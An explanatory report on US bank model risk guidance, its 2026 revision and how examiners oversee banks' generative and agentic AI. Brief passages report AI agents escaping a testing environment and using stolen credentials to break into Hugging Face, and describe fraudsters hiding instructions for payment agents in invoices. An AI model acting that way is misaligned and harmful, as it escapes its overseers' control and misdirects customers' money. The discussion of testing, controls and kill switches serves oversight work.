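More fundamentally, the index measures only who is applying, not whether they repay. If rising unemployment doubled the default rate in every band while the mix of scores stayed the same, the index would be zero even though the score's predictions were badly wrong. The bank therefore has to continue its outcomes analysis as well.

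If loan officers often override the score and their choices turn out better, the score probably needs rebuilding. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to track these overrides and their results, control changes to a model's code, and check that its data feeds remained accurate.

Monitoring should produce regular reports and, when performance declines, a decision to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the score. It fails when the bank sets alarm thresholds so loose that they are never crossed, or when the reports go to people who have no power to act on them.

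### Governance and audit

Governance determines who is responsible for each of these steps. Under the 2011 guidance, a model owner in the business was responsible for the score's use and performance, and risk-control staff could restrict its use. The board or its delegates approved the bank's model policies and reviewed them every year. The 2026 guidance replaces these roles with a general recommendation that banks assign responsibilities clearly and watch for conflicts of interest.

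Internal auditors check the process without repeating the validation. In our example, they might sample recent loan decisions to confirm that the bank used the approved version of the score and applied the validators' conditions. They report their findings to management and the board.

An audit can go wrong by checking that every form exists but not whether the work had any effect. The 2011 guidance contained a better test: looking for cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. If a bank's validators have approved every model unchanged for five years, its developers may be excellent, but an auditor should look into the reason.

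### How the 2011 guidance spread and drew complaints

The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017, after the Federal Reserve and OCC. *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) reports that the FDIC had already been applying it to its larger and more complex banks. In its *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the FDIC said it did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The Federal Reserve and OCC had set no minimum size and told all their banks to apply the guidance in proportion to their use of models.

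The guidance's legal status was also uncertain. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had never submitted SR 11-7. The Government Accountability Office's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under that act because it had a substantial effect on how banks operated, even though it did not bind them.

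The most concrete complaint concerned annual validation. In 2011 the agencies had asked banks to review each model at least once a year, which could mean simply confirming that earlier validation work was still good. They had also asked banks to repeat the full validation at "some fixed interval," without saying how long. Many people took the two requests together to mean a full validation every year. The OCC's October bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2025), describes small, uncomplicated banks that had validated every model annually, or had set up in-house modeling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable, whether or not their risks justified it.

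The OCC told community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that it did not require them to validate their models every year. It also promised not to criticize a bank solely for the frequency or scope of validation the bank had reasonably chosen.

In April 2025, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for larger banks, went further and called for the repeal of SR 11-7. In October it told the White House that outdated model frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) made a milder request, asking for clarification of how the existing guidance applied to banks, nonbanks and their service providers.

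Senior model risk managers at the banks opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call to scrap SR 11-7, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They wanted consistent supervision and audit. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since banks bear the compliance costs and the guidance gives model risk managers much of their authority.

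### What changed in April 2026

The agencies issued the new guidance without first publishing a draft for comment, as they had in 2011. They gave supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as their reasons. The main differences are:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; "mathematical" dropped; simple arithmetic and rules without underlying theory excluded |
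| AI covered | No mention of AI, so whatever met the definition | AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
| Size of bank | All banks, in proportion; for the FDIC, generally $1 billion and above | Expected to be most relevant above $30 billion |
| Validation frequency | Review at least yearly; full validation at a fixed interval | No set interval; depends on the model and how it changes |
| Vendor models | Get evidence and test results from the vendor, validate the bank's own use, plan for losing the vendor | Understand, validate and monitor the model; no mention of a contingency plan |
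| Internal audit | A detailed list of checks, with findings reported to the board | Evaluate whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Legal force | Not binding, but written as supervisory expectations | Expressly unenforceable |

The $30 billion figure is not a strict cutoff. A $20 billion bank could still find the guidance relevant if it relied heavily on complex models or did business outside traditional community banking, such as automatically approving loans for several fintech partners. The figure matches the OCC's upper limit for community banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's law firm memo, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

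The agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism," but a footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. In a letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC wrote that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, but it omitted "alone" from a press release issued the same day (FDIC, 2026). The letter's wording fits the footnote better.

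The agencies withdrew four sets of documents, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the FDIC's letter list under their various numbers:

- the 2011 guidance itself (SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12), with the FDIC's 2017 adoption of it (FIL-22-2017)
- a 2021 joint statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering (SR 21-8, OCC Bulletin 2021-19 and FIL-27-2021)
- the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC Bulletin 1997-24)
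- the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, the OCC's manual for examiners

Two of the withdrawn documents covered common uses of AI. The 1997 bulletin dealt specifically with credit scores and included an appendix on their safety and compliance problems. The 2021 statement clarified which anti-money-laundering systems count as models and how banks could update them quickly. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that no stand-alone guidance now covers those points.

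### Less box-ticking or weaker challenge

Supporters of the revision argue that the old guidance had become a checklist. The OCC's account of community banks is good evidence for this. A small bank that pays for a full validation of a simple model every year has less to spend on the models that could hurt it. Bowman adds that supervisors had gradually extended the guidance beyond its original purpose. Rating models by materiality is a sensible response because it lets a bank concentrate on its credit-scoring model and spend little on its marketing model.

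However, the OCC's evidence concerns small banks, and the agency had already told them in October 2025 that they could validate their models less often. This evidence supports the $30 billion threshold much better than it supports cutting the detailed material for banks above it. Neither the OCC's bulletin nor the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the cover letter to the new text, gives figures on how much unnecessary work large banks were doing.

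Critics worry most about independence. The 2011 guidance called for validators with no stake in the result, explicit authority to challenge developers and pay tied to the quality of their reviews. It also explained that a bank can't leave validation to the people who use a model because they rarely question results that favor them. A lending team whose bonuses depend on loan volume, for example, is unlikely to complain that a credit model leads to too many approvals. In 2026 the agencies still want "sufficient independence," but they base their assessment of validation on its rigor and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure." An examiner can see from an organization chart whether validators report to the head of lending, but needs more time and expertise to judge whether their work was rigorous.

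The principle changed less than this contrast suggests. In 2011 the agencies had already written that independence was not an end in itself and that they would judge it by actions and outcomes. They allowed developers to do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it. A separate department can also approve every model it receives, which an organization chart would not show.

The loss of the practical methods is more serious. Orrick lists override analysis, early warning measures, checks on computer code and specific benchmarking procedures among the material the agencies cut. Banks may still use these methods, but a validator who wants to delay a launch until someone has studied the overrides can no longer point to a federal document, and must persuade colleagues who want to release the product on the merits alone. The methods also matter more for machine learning than for the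 scorecards of 2011, because a validator who cannot read a model's logic depends more on monitoring its results. The agencies could have kept them as examples without making them compulsory.

The new treatment of spreadsheets shows a similar trade-off. In 2011 the agencies warned that spreadsheets and other tools built by their users were "particularly prone to model risk." The 2026 definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, which spares banks much paperwork. But a misplaced formula that feeds the wrong income figure into a sophisticated credit score can still cause bad loans, so the bank needs to catch it when it checks the score's inputs.

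*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, draws a comparison with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how badly assets could fall together, without enough independent challenge. It accepts that the old framework suited some newer AI poorly, but objects mainly to removing it without a replacement. That objection is strongest for generative and agentic AI, which the agencies left out of the new guidance. The agencies did provide a replacement for conventional machine-learning scores, though it is less detailed than the old framework.

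The immediate reaction was bewilderment. In *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, one model risk executive told Risk.net that nobody knew what to do and described "a state of mass confusion". Advisers have since mostly advised caution. The consultancy Patomak suggests in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that banks may want to keep annual reviews for their most material models. Another consultancy, CRA (2026), says a bank should be able to explain which of its methods are models, which models are material and why it has tightened or loosened controls. A large bank that follows this advice will keep much of its old program and drop only the parts it can show were unnecessary.

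The OCC has since given its examiners a framework on AI that extends to credit decisions and includes a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions." Examiners at national banks therefore have a second, newer document to consult when they look at a machine-learning credit score.

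## Generative and agentic AI outside the model guidance

The April 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC gives banks a method for checking machine-learning credit scores, but it excludes generative and agentic AI models, such as those behind a bank's chatbot or payment agent. The guidance addresses these models only in a footnote, where the agencies give no reason for the exclusion except that the models are "novel and rapidly evolving."

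### What the footnote leaves out

The agencies based this exclusion on technology, so the guidance can cover one system but not another that does the same job. Suppose a bank sorts customer complaints into urgent and routine. The guidance applies if the bank uses a conventional classifier, which estimates the probability that each complaint is urgent, but not if it uses a language model to read and label the complaints.

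The agencies define neither "generative" nor "agentic," and some models are borderline. Engineers often build a classifier by taking a language model and replacing the part that writes text with one that outputs a probability. The classifier generates no text, so it probably falls within the guidance, but a bank could argue otherwise.

The footnote matters less for many chatbots, because the agencies' definition requires a model to produce "quantitative estimates," and a paragraph explaining an overdraft fee is not one. The exclusion matters more when a generative system produces a number, such as a borrower's chance of default or a rating of how suspicious a payment looks, because a bank would otherwise have good reason to treat the system as a model. The 2011 guidance did not address the question because, as Sullivan & Cromwell notes, it predated generative AI.

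Banks still have general duties when they use generative or agentic AI. The agencies write in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The ban on unsafe or unsound practices and the laws on lending, payments, privacy and money laundering still apply, so a bank that lets a poorly tested agent move customers' money could face enforcement. The framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 covers some of what the guidance leaves out. The OCC describes it as "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI than to other kinds, but it applies only to the banks that the OCC supervises.

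### The missing request for information

When the agencies issued the guidance, the OCC wrote that they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future." It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including the generative and agentic AI that the guidance leaves out. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, the agencies do not appear to have published the request.

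The law firm Goodwin took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. Its *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) also reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman had called for an assessment of whether the existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future." Her interest makes new guidance more likely, but the 2021 request for information on AI had led to no joint guidance on the subject four years later.

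In a March response to NIST, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary guidance on AI agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). The bank regulators announced the exclusion a month later. The trade groups would probably make much the same request of the regulators, who also need data that trade groups rarely volunteer, such as how often banks' agents make mistakes and how many of those mistakes reach customers.

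### Why ordinary validation fits badly

A validator can thoroughly test a credit-scoring model because it takes a fixed list of inputs, gives the same score whenever those inputs are the same, and makes predictions that can eventually be checked against whether each borrower repays or defaults. Generative systems lack most of these properties.

Generative and agentic AI systems have open-ended inputs and outputs. A validator can test a credit-scoring model by raising an applicant's income by $100 and seeing how the score moves. A question to a chatbot can't be changed by a measured amount, so the nearest equivalent is to reword it. "Can I get my overdraft fee back?" and "Is the $35 refundable?" should get the same answer, and so should thousands of other versions, some of them misspelled or in Spanish. The validator can try only a small sample and can't be sure the system treats the rest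 the same way.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the output can still change. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may change too.

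Asking a chatbot a question once is weak evidence that it answers that question reliably. If it gets the question wrong one time in ten, a validator who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the validator would have to ask 29 times.

Two studies from 2025 measured how much outputs vary on financial tasks. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco gave five language models three tasks: answering questions from company filings, summarizing data in a fixed format and writing database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while the largest, with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. That figure is imprecise because each combination had only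 16 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36%.

Wang and Wang, in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment with more reassuring results. They tested three OpenAI models on financial news, earnings calls, company reports and central bank statements, repeating each task 50 times and collecting more than 3.4 million outputs. The models were almost perfectly consistent when sorting texts into two categories or judging whether the tone was positive, but varied more on complex tasks such as summarizing and free writing. They were also more consistent than human experts, and combining the answers from three to five runs removed much of the variation.

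Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a bank would find today. Consistency will probably still depend on the task, because a two-way choice leaves much less room for variation than a page of prose. A consistent model can also be inaccurate, for example if it misreads the same table in the same way 50 times.

Measuring accuracy is hard when there is no single correct result. Ten analysts could write ten good summaries of the same annual report, and no later event will show which was best. Someone has to grade each output, but people are slow and disagree with one another, so developers often use a second language model, which also needs validating. For example, if 1% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, it will flag 278 out of 10,000 answers. Only 80 of those will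 be bad, and the grader will miss another 20 bad answers. A validator who treated every flagged answer as bad would estimate the error rate at 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate.

Most banks rent their language models, and a supplier may retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or adjust its safety filters. Any of these changes can make a bank's earlier test results out of date. A bank can sometimes keep using the same version, but only until the supplier retires it. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's examiner framework, banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that give varying answers or that suppliers update continuously.

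Agents add another difficulty because their errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. So nearly one task in five contains a mistake, even though each step looks reliable when tested alone. At 99.9% per step, the probability of an error-free task rises to 98%. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they sometimes correct their mistakes and because an early error can make later ones more likely. An agent that picks the wrong payee at step 3 may carry out the remaining 17 steps correctly and still send the money to the wrong person. Validators therefore have to test whole tasks as well as single steps, preferably in a copy of the bank's systems where no money moves.

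### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the $50 billion bank tests its payment agent on 300 whole tasks and finds no failures. It might be tempted to conclude that the agent almost never fails. But if the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

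Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation. If customers use the agent 100,000 times a month, a 1% failure rate means about 1,000 failed tasks. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests don't rule out 1,000.

| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 990 |
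| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. If a person needs five minutes to check each result, 3,000 tests take 250 hours. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation is also too favorable to the bank, because it assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble what customers will ask. Tests that consist of 300 rewordings of 30 basic requests are not independent, and customers will ask things that the testers did not think of. If the supplier changes the model, the bank can no longer be sure that the old results apply and may have to start counting again. Fraudsters also don't choose their requests at random. Someone who hides an instruction to the agent in an invoice will keep trying until one version works, and a failure rate measured on ordinary requests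 is a poor guide to how long that will take.

How much this matters depends on the harm a failure does. A thousand misdirected payments could be far more harmful than a thousand wrong answers about branch opening hours. For the payment agent, the bank would do better to limit the damage, for example by capping the size of payments or delaying those to new payees, than to rely on testing alone to show that failures are rare enough.

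### A language model that feeds a credit score

Many systems combine ordinary machine learning with generative AI. Suppose a bank scores personal loan applicants with a machine-learning model that uses their monthly income, which a language model reads from uploaded payslips. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model, because the language model is generative.

In practice, the guidance indirectly covers the reader's output because the score uses it. Poor inputs add to a model's inherent risk, and the agencies include a critical assessment of data quality among the tests that developers may carry out. A validator who examined the score but ignored where the income figures came from would be doing a poor job by the guidance's standards. But the guidance doesn't call for anyone to record the reader itself in the model inventory or to check it again after the supplier updates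 it.

The usual monitoring could easily miss the problem. Suppose the reader records annual pay as monthly pay on 1% of applications, which moves those applicants from the lowest score band to the highest. The population stability index, calculated with the four bands from the earlier example, would rise by only about 0.001, a hundredth of the level at which lenders usually start to investigate. A bank with 5,000 applications a month would be scoring 50 of those applicants on twelve times their real income.

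Yet this payslip reader is easier to validate than a chatbot. Each payslip has one correct reading, so a validator can check a sample by hand and count the errors. That avoids most of the difficulties of validating a chatbot, but the agencies excluded both systems from the model guidance in the same words.

The boundary is less clear if the language model reads an applicant's employment history and rates its stability from 1 to 10. The rating is a quantitative estimate that the score uses as a variable. The footnote, read literally, still excludes the language model. But the validator can't judge whether the score is conceptually sound without knowing what the rating measures, so it makes sense to validate the two together.

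A bank could also use an AI agent to request missing documents, run its credit-scoring model and send out the decision. The guidance still covers the scoring model, because being run by an agent does not make the model agentic. The guidance does not cover the agent's choice of which documents to request, even though that choice can affect who gets a loan.

### Prudent delay, a gap, or enough tools already

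The argument for excluding these systems is that any detailed guidance would soon be wrong. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework, but that banks must still govern it despite the exclusion. The history of the 2011 guidance gives the argument for exclusion some support. That guidance stayed in force for 15 years, and some small banks turned its advice on validation into an annual routine. Early rules for chatbots could have locked in methods that suited few models beyond those of 2026.

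But rapid change is a better argument against prescribing detailed methods than against setting principles. Documenting a system's purpose, having someone independent challenge it and monitoring its performance are as useful for an agent as for a credit score. The OCC also weakened the argument when it issued a framework for examining the technology, seven months after calling it too novel for the guidance. The OCC called the framework a "living document" and said it would update it regularly to keep up with changes. The three agencies could have attached something similar to the April guidance.

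Critics see the exclusion as a gap. The American Banker opinion piece that recalled the models of 2008 criticizes leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase looks so large partly because the count must have started from a very low base, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The figure also isn't specific to banks. A stronger argument for the critics is that even after 300 tests without a failure, a bank has no agreed way of knowing whether to launch.

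State officials entered the debate in September 2026, when 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote to congressional leaders. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system," as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), whose headline leaves out one of the states. Their main evidence was a series of incidents at AI developers. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the officials want in any federal law:

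- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders free of pressure to maximize profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development
- no override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal protections

In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasts the letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance and concludes that the attorneys general want Congress to go the other way. Pape is right about the direction, but the agencies' guidance is for banks, while the attorneys general want to regulate AI developers. The Illinois announcement does not mention the bank guidance. Such a law could still help banks. A bank can't retrain a supplier's model to stop it from working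 around restrictions, but it would at least learn from federal safety tests how often the model does so. The bank would still have to find out what the model does with access to the bank's own payment systems.

Patrick Harker, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, takes a calmer view. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) accepts that the recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have some tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely. The OCC's record supports this up to a point. Before it had any framework devoted to AI, the agency had issued 17 findings on AI that banks had to correct. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published new questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026), in *State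 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

These tools help an examiner find out whether a bank has failed to test its agent or to make someone responsible for it. They help less when the bank has done both. If a bank shows an examiner 300 error-free tests of a payment agent, the examiner has no federal standard for deciding whether 300 is enough, and two examiners could reasonably disagree.

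## How examiners inspect a bank's use of AI

On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a supervisory framework for evaluating how banks use AI in their ordinary business. It gives examiners a common list of topics to cover when they review a system such as the payment agent. Examiners had had little written material to work from since April, when the OCC (2026) withdrew the "Model Risk Management" booklet from their handbook and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new model guidance.

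The framework covers its sixteen components in only about ten pages. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC groups the components under six pillars, each with its own main concern:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
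| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is not fit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; model risk management extensions; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
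| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

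Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, which is why the table has eighteen entries.

Most of these headings would be familiar to anyone who has been through a bank examination, but the OCC adds new material under them, which Morrison Foerster summarizes component by component. Data governance, for instance, extends to data that an AI system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. If a customer types an account number into a chatbot, the number may end up in a log that the bank's privacy staff do not know about.

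Under cybersecurity, a bank may treat an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, the points where an intruder could get in. An agent that can read email and send payments gives an attacker a possible route from email to payments. Operational resilience can also cover agents the bank doesn't own. A customer's personal AI agent might log in and move money, and the bank needs to be able to cope if it goes wrong.

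The OCC holds that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties and could help the bank meet them. But AI's speed and opacity can also make violations harder to notice.

### Consequences before sophistication

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse increase. For a use with serious consequences, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failure. A bank may classify its systems by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much deciding and acting the bank hands over to the system), rather than by their technical sophistication.

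Banks apply such a principle through risk tiering, which means sorting their AI uses into levels and attaching a set of controls to each level. Under the framework, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The assessment could consider nine factors, according to Morrison Foerster. The OCC provides a tiering method and tier definitions but labels both "illustrative," so a bank can choose its own tiers.

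The OCC's contrast between a simple rules-based agent and a sophisticated drafting model illustrates how the factors apply. The agent might pay a supplier's invoice whenever it matches a purchase order, without human approval. The drafting model might be a rented language model that writes first drafts of internal memos for employees to edit.

| Factor | Rules-based payment agent | Drafting model |
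|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | Money leaves the bank | An employee receives a poor draft |
| Reversibility | Low once the payee has withdrawn the money | High, since the employee can delete the draft |
| Customer and financial impact | Potentially large | Mostly wasted time |
| Autonomy | Acts without approval | Only proposes text |
| Data sensitivity | Suppliers' account details | Depends on what employees paste in |
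| Explainability | High, since anyone can read the rules | Low |
| Provenance (where the system and its data come from) | The bank's own code | A supplier's model, with training data the bank can't inspect |
| Permission scope | Can start transactions | Has no access to other systems |
| Interdependencies | Linked to payment and accounting systems | Few |

The drafting model is the safer system, even though it looks worse on explainability and provenance. Suppose each system handles 400 items a day and the average invoice is $5,000. If a faulty update makes the agent pay every invoice twice and nobody notices for a day, the bank sends out an extra $2 million. If one draft in 20 contains a serious mistake, the drafting model produces 20 bad drafts a day, and employees who catch 90% of them let two through to their colleagues. The agent therefore needs closer monitoring, even though it might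 run for a year without a mistake.

The bank might write three tiers for itself:

- **Low:** tools that only assist employees. The bank lists them in its inventory and samples their output occasionally.
- **Medium:** tools whose output reaches customers or informs decisions about them. The bank adds independent testing and regular human review.
- **High:** systems that move money or decide about customers on their own. The bank also sets hard limits, monitors continuously and rehearses shutting the system down.

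The payment agent belongs in the high tier, a customer chatbot in the middle tier and the drafting model in the low tier. A bank that sorted these systems by sophistication would probably have put the payment agent in the low tier.

The OCC's example is an easy one because the two systems have very different permissions. If the bank gave a language model the same power to pay invoices, sophistication would matter a good deal. A tester can list everything the rules-based agent could do, but the language model might follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice, or complete its task in a way nobody anticipated. The OCC's principle can cover this difference, because a wider range of possible actions means worse potential consequences. But a bank that takes the principle as permission to ignore the technology will underestimate those consequences.

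A tier can also become wrong without any change to the software. If loan officers start pasting the drafting model's text into memos for the credit committee, the model is influencing lending decisions. The bank may not notice this material change because nobody has released a new version.

### From the first request to the conclusions

Suppose OCC examiners plan to look at the $50 billion bank's payment agent, the one that moves customers' money. They first decide how much of their time the agent deserves, which depends on how material it is to the bank. Then, usually some weeks before the main work, they send the bank a list of documents they want. The framework's components suggest what would be on it:

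- the inventory of AI uses, with an owner and a risk rating for each
- a statement of what the agent is for, what it must not do, who can start it and which data and systems it can reach
- test results and the reports of independent reviewers
- records of incidents, significant changes and exceptions to the bank's own controls
- plans for stopping the agent and making payments without it

The examiners compare these documents with one another and with the system. For example, the purpose statement might limit the agent to payees the customer has already approved, while the access settings let it add new ones. That mismatch is worth raising even if the agent has never added a payee, because only the agent's behavior prevents it from doing so.

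Interviews help examiners find out whether the human controls work in practice. Suppose one employee approves 600 of the agent's payments in an eight-hour shift, which leaves an average of 48 seconds for each with no breaks. If the employee hasn't rejected a payment in six months, the agent may be very accurate, or the employee may be approving payments without reading them. The OCC lists operating volume among the factors that can determine the level of human involvement.

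The OCC checks whether a human on the loop has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If an AI agent sends five payments a minute and the bank takes ten minutes to shut it down after an alarm, 50 more payments will go out. With a cap of $2,000 per payment, the bank could lose up to $100,000. It may find this acceptable, but it should have worked out the figure before the examination.

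Examiners then take a sample of payments and trace each one from the customer's request to the receiving account. A random sample is poor at finding rare failures. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 94% chance of containing no errors. It therefore makes sense to add deliberately chosen payments, such as the largest ones, the first payments to new payees and those that customers complained about. Similarly, the OCC says a bank's own monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm.

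The framework ties the range, rigor and frequency of testing to the materiality of the use but sets no pass mark, so it doesn't settle whether the bank's 300 tests without a failure are enough. An examiner who follows it would ask how much the bank could lose if the true failure rate is 1%, which 300 clean tests can't rule out. The loss might be tolerable with low caps and a delay on payments to new payees, but 300 tests are plainly too few if the agent can empty an account. Examiners have to use their judgment in the wide range of cases between these two.

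At the end of an examination, examiners normally discuss their preliminary conclusions with management so that the bank can correct factual errors. They then put their conclusions in writing. A serious weakness can become a matter requiring attention, a type of finding for which the OCC (2026) and FDIC adopted a new rule in August. Departing from the framework is not itself a violation, so examiners need another basis for criticism. "The bank can't stop payments that it knows to be wrong" is a stronger criticism than "The bank has no shutdown procedure of the kind the framework describes" because it identifies a danger to the bank and its customers.

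### What examiners asked in June and October

Examiners were asking about AI months before the framework came out. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, recounts a June 12 Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, in writing and in person. This went further than the practice officials had described to GAO a year earlier, when they said they reviewed a bank's AI if their planning identified it as a relevant risk.

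The questions concentrated on higher-risk work such as lending, verifying customers' identities and checking payments against sanctions lists. Examiners asked banks:

- what technical limits they had placed on their models, and how people reviewed the output
- whether they had a kill switch, meaning a way to disable a system in an emergency
- which employees had the power to step in, and what the documented backup plan was
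- whether suppliers, and the suppliers' own subcontractors, met standards comparable to the bank's
- how they would disentangle themselves from a supplier whose system was compromised

They also asked whether AI tools were using information they weren't authorized to use. A bank can block a tool from opening a file, but it is harder to stop the tool from inferring what the file contains. For example, an employee's AI assistant that can't see medical records but can see card payments could infer from regular payments to a cancer clinic that someone probably has cancer. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) also lists such inferences among the regulators' main concerns.

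Both accounts rely on the same Reuters report, which cited three unnamed people, so they don't confirm each other. The Federal Reserve declined to comment to PYMNTS. The OCC's later framework covers nearly all of the same subjects, which gives some support to the account of the OCC's part. PYMNTS reports that in June the agencies only wanted to understand how banks were using AI. They were not requiring particular practices, but a bank that had to tell them it had no kill switch would probably have started building one.

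By October, examiners were asking more about security. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. Examiners asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. This report also relied on unnamed sources. Two described the US regulators' scrutiny, and three described the questions.

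The question about Chinese technology covers different risks. A bank that sends customer data to a company in China has a privacy problem that it would avoid by running a Chinese model on its own computers, although the model could still have hidden flaws. A model's origin is also a poor guide to who might misuse it. Anand and colleagues cite an assessment by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that a person in China probably used both a Chinese-developed agent and Claude Code, a product of the American company Anthropic, to attack South Korean banks.

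Human oversight is difficult in cyber defense. An AI agent that must wait for approval before disconnecting an infected computer may be too slow to stop an attack, while one that acts alone could disconnect the bank's payment system by mistake. A bank might apply tiering by consequence to single actions instead of whole systems. It could let the agent isolate an employee's laptop immediately but require a person's approval before it touches anything customers depend on.

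Control has become a more pressing question as agents work for longer. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that can run for hours without human intervention, according to Tolomia. Nobody can approve each step, so the bank has to rely on limits set beforehand and on a person who can stop the agent in time.

### What the OCC disclaims, and whether banks will listen

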